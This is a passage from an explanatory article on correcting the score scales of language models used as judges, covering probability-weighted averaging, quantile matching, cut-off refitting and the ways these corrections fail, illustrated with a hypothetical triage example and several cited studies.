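The correction in the triage example works only if the model's answer probabilities distinguish between patients who share a letter. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on pairs of chatbot answers in which the better answer was known. When models scored each answer from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B's in 35%. In those tied pairs, the probability-weighted average score was higher for the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

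Across all their tests, the average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Averaging helped less when the models reasoned before scoring. For GPT-4o, reasoning cut the typical spread of the probabilities from about 10% of the scale to 4%, because the model had nearly settled on one number by the time it gave a score. Developers can instead sample many answers, each with its own reasoning, and count how often each score appears. Maia Polo and colleagues sampled 50 answers per case for the open models but considered this too expensive for the GPT models.

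Even very lopsided probabilities can be useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on a single score for 83% of the answers about images. Kumar and colleagues used its probabilities to build ranges meant to contain the human score 90% of the time, and these ranges were narrower than the other two models'. They were still about 2.9 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, so they help little with a single case.

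Girrbach and colleagues found that probability-weighted scores raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 76% to 80%, but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%. Llama's correlation with reference ratings hardly changed, at 0.60 compared with 0.61 for plain ten-point ratings. Subasic and colleagues found that applying quantile matching to the full probabilities instead of single scores left the median error at 0.53 and reduced the distance between distributions only from 0.26 to 0.24.

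Combining many small judgments can also produce a finer score. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) turn a scoring guide into a fixed checklist, have the model cite evidence for its answers, and combine the results by regression and quantile matching. On student essays scored by GPT-4o-mini, agreement with human scores was 0.46 for plain scores and 0.71 for the full method (1 is perfect). Applying the same regression and quantile matching to the plain scores raised agreement only to 0.54. About a third of the gain therefore came from correcting the scale, and the rest needed information that the plain scores didn't contain. On summaries the full method's advantage was smaller, and with 100 labelled examples the corrected plain scores did slightly better than the full method.

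Another approach has the model write an opinion, then assigns a rating by comparing the text with sample statements for each point on the scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports a variance of 0.87 for these ratings, compared with 0.21–0.23 for ratings that language models gave directly. But on the paper's labelled test cases, the text-based ratings were exactly right 65–77% of the time, compared with 83–87% for the direct ratings, so some of the wider spread may be error.

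### When a correction fails

Emergencies are rare, so a random sample may contain too few to estimate the top cut-off. If 2% of patients are emergencies, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. The finding that 100 to 200 labelled examples are often enough comes from ratings of chatbot answers and summaries, and may not carry over to triage. Developers can add emergencies to the sample, but they then have to correct for the altered case mix.

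A correction that used to work can also fail when the case mix changes. In the triage example with the informative average, 80% of true Ds and 20% of true Cs are above the top cut-off, so 80% of the patients the model sends to the emergency department belong there. At a clinic with 20 true Ds and 200 true Cs, the model would send 16 Ds and 40 Cs using the same cut-off, so only 29% of the patients sent would be real emergencies. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed emergency is. Refitting quantile matching to the clinic's ratings while still assigning 25% to each level would send a quarter of all its patients to the emergency department.

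New model versions need new corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked essays much more harshly than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a rule fitted to the older model would leave the newer one's marks too low. A new prompt can also shift the score scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tried three prompts for scoring solutions to research-level mathematics. The scale changed with the prompt, but each of two GPT-OSS models ranked the solutions in nearly the same order under all three (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, averaging 64 scores per solution). When the scale shifts but the ranking holds, developers can keep the ranking and refit the cut-offs.

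Stretching ratings that are already calibrated adds error, as it did for the uncertain judge described earlier. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. When asked how likely simulated shoppers were to buy a product, models mostly answered 3 out of 5 and almost never 1 or 5. Prompting them to use the upper end of the scale made the distribution slightly more like that of real shoppers but made the models worse at telling which products people preferred.

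### What a successful correction says about the cause

If new cut-offs recover emergencies that a model had rated C, its output must have contained information that distinguished them from true C cases, so a lack of information about the patient's condition can't fully explain the original ratings. But this doesn't show that preference training misplaced the original cut-offs. A vague description of the levels, a shortage of extreme examples in the training data or a tendency already present in the base model could have done the same, and the correction would work in each case.

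A model may still have the information even when a correction fails. Qwen3 14B's probability-weighted scores identified the better answer only 64% of the time, but Girrbach and colleagues reached 78% with a probe trained on the model's internal activity.

Researchers could still use cut-offs to help test the causal claim by fitting them in the before-and-after experiment described earlier, on a common severity scale based on clinicians' ratings. If the lowest cut-off moved down and the highest moved up while the model ranked patients as well as before, training would have made it less likely to use the end levels for patients of the same severity. If the cut-offs were already that far apart before preference training, the cause would lie in an earlier stage.
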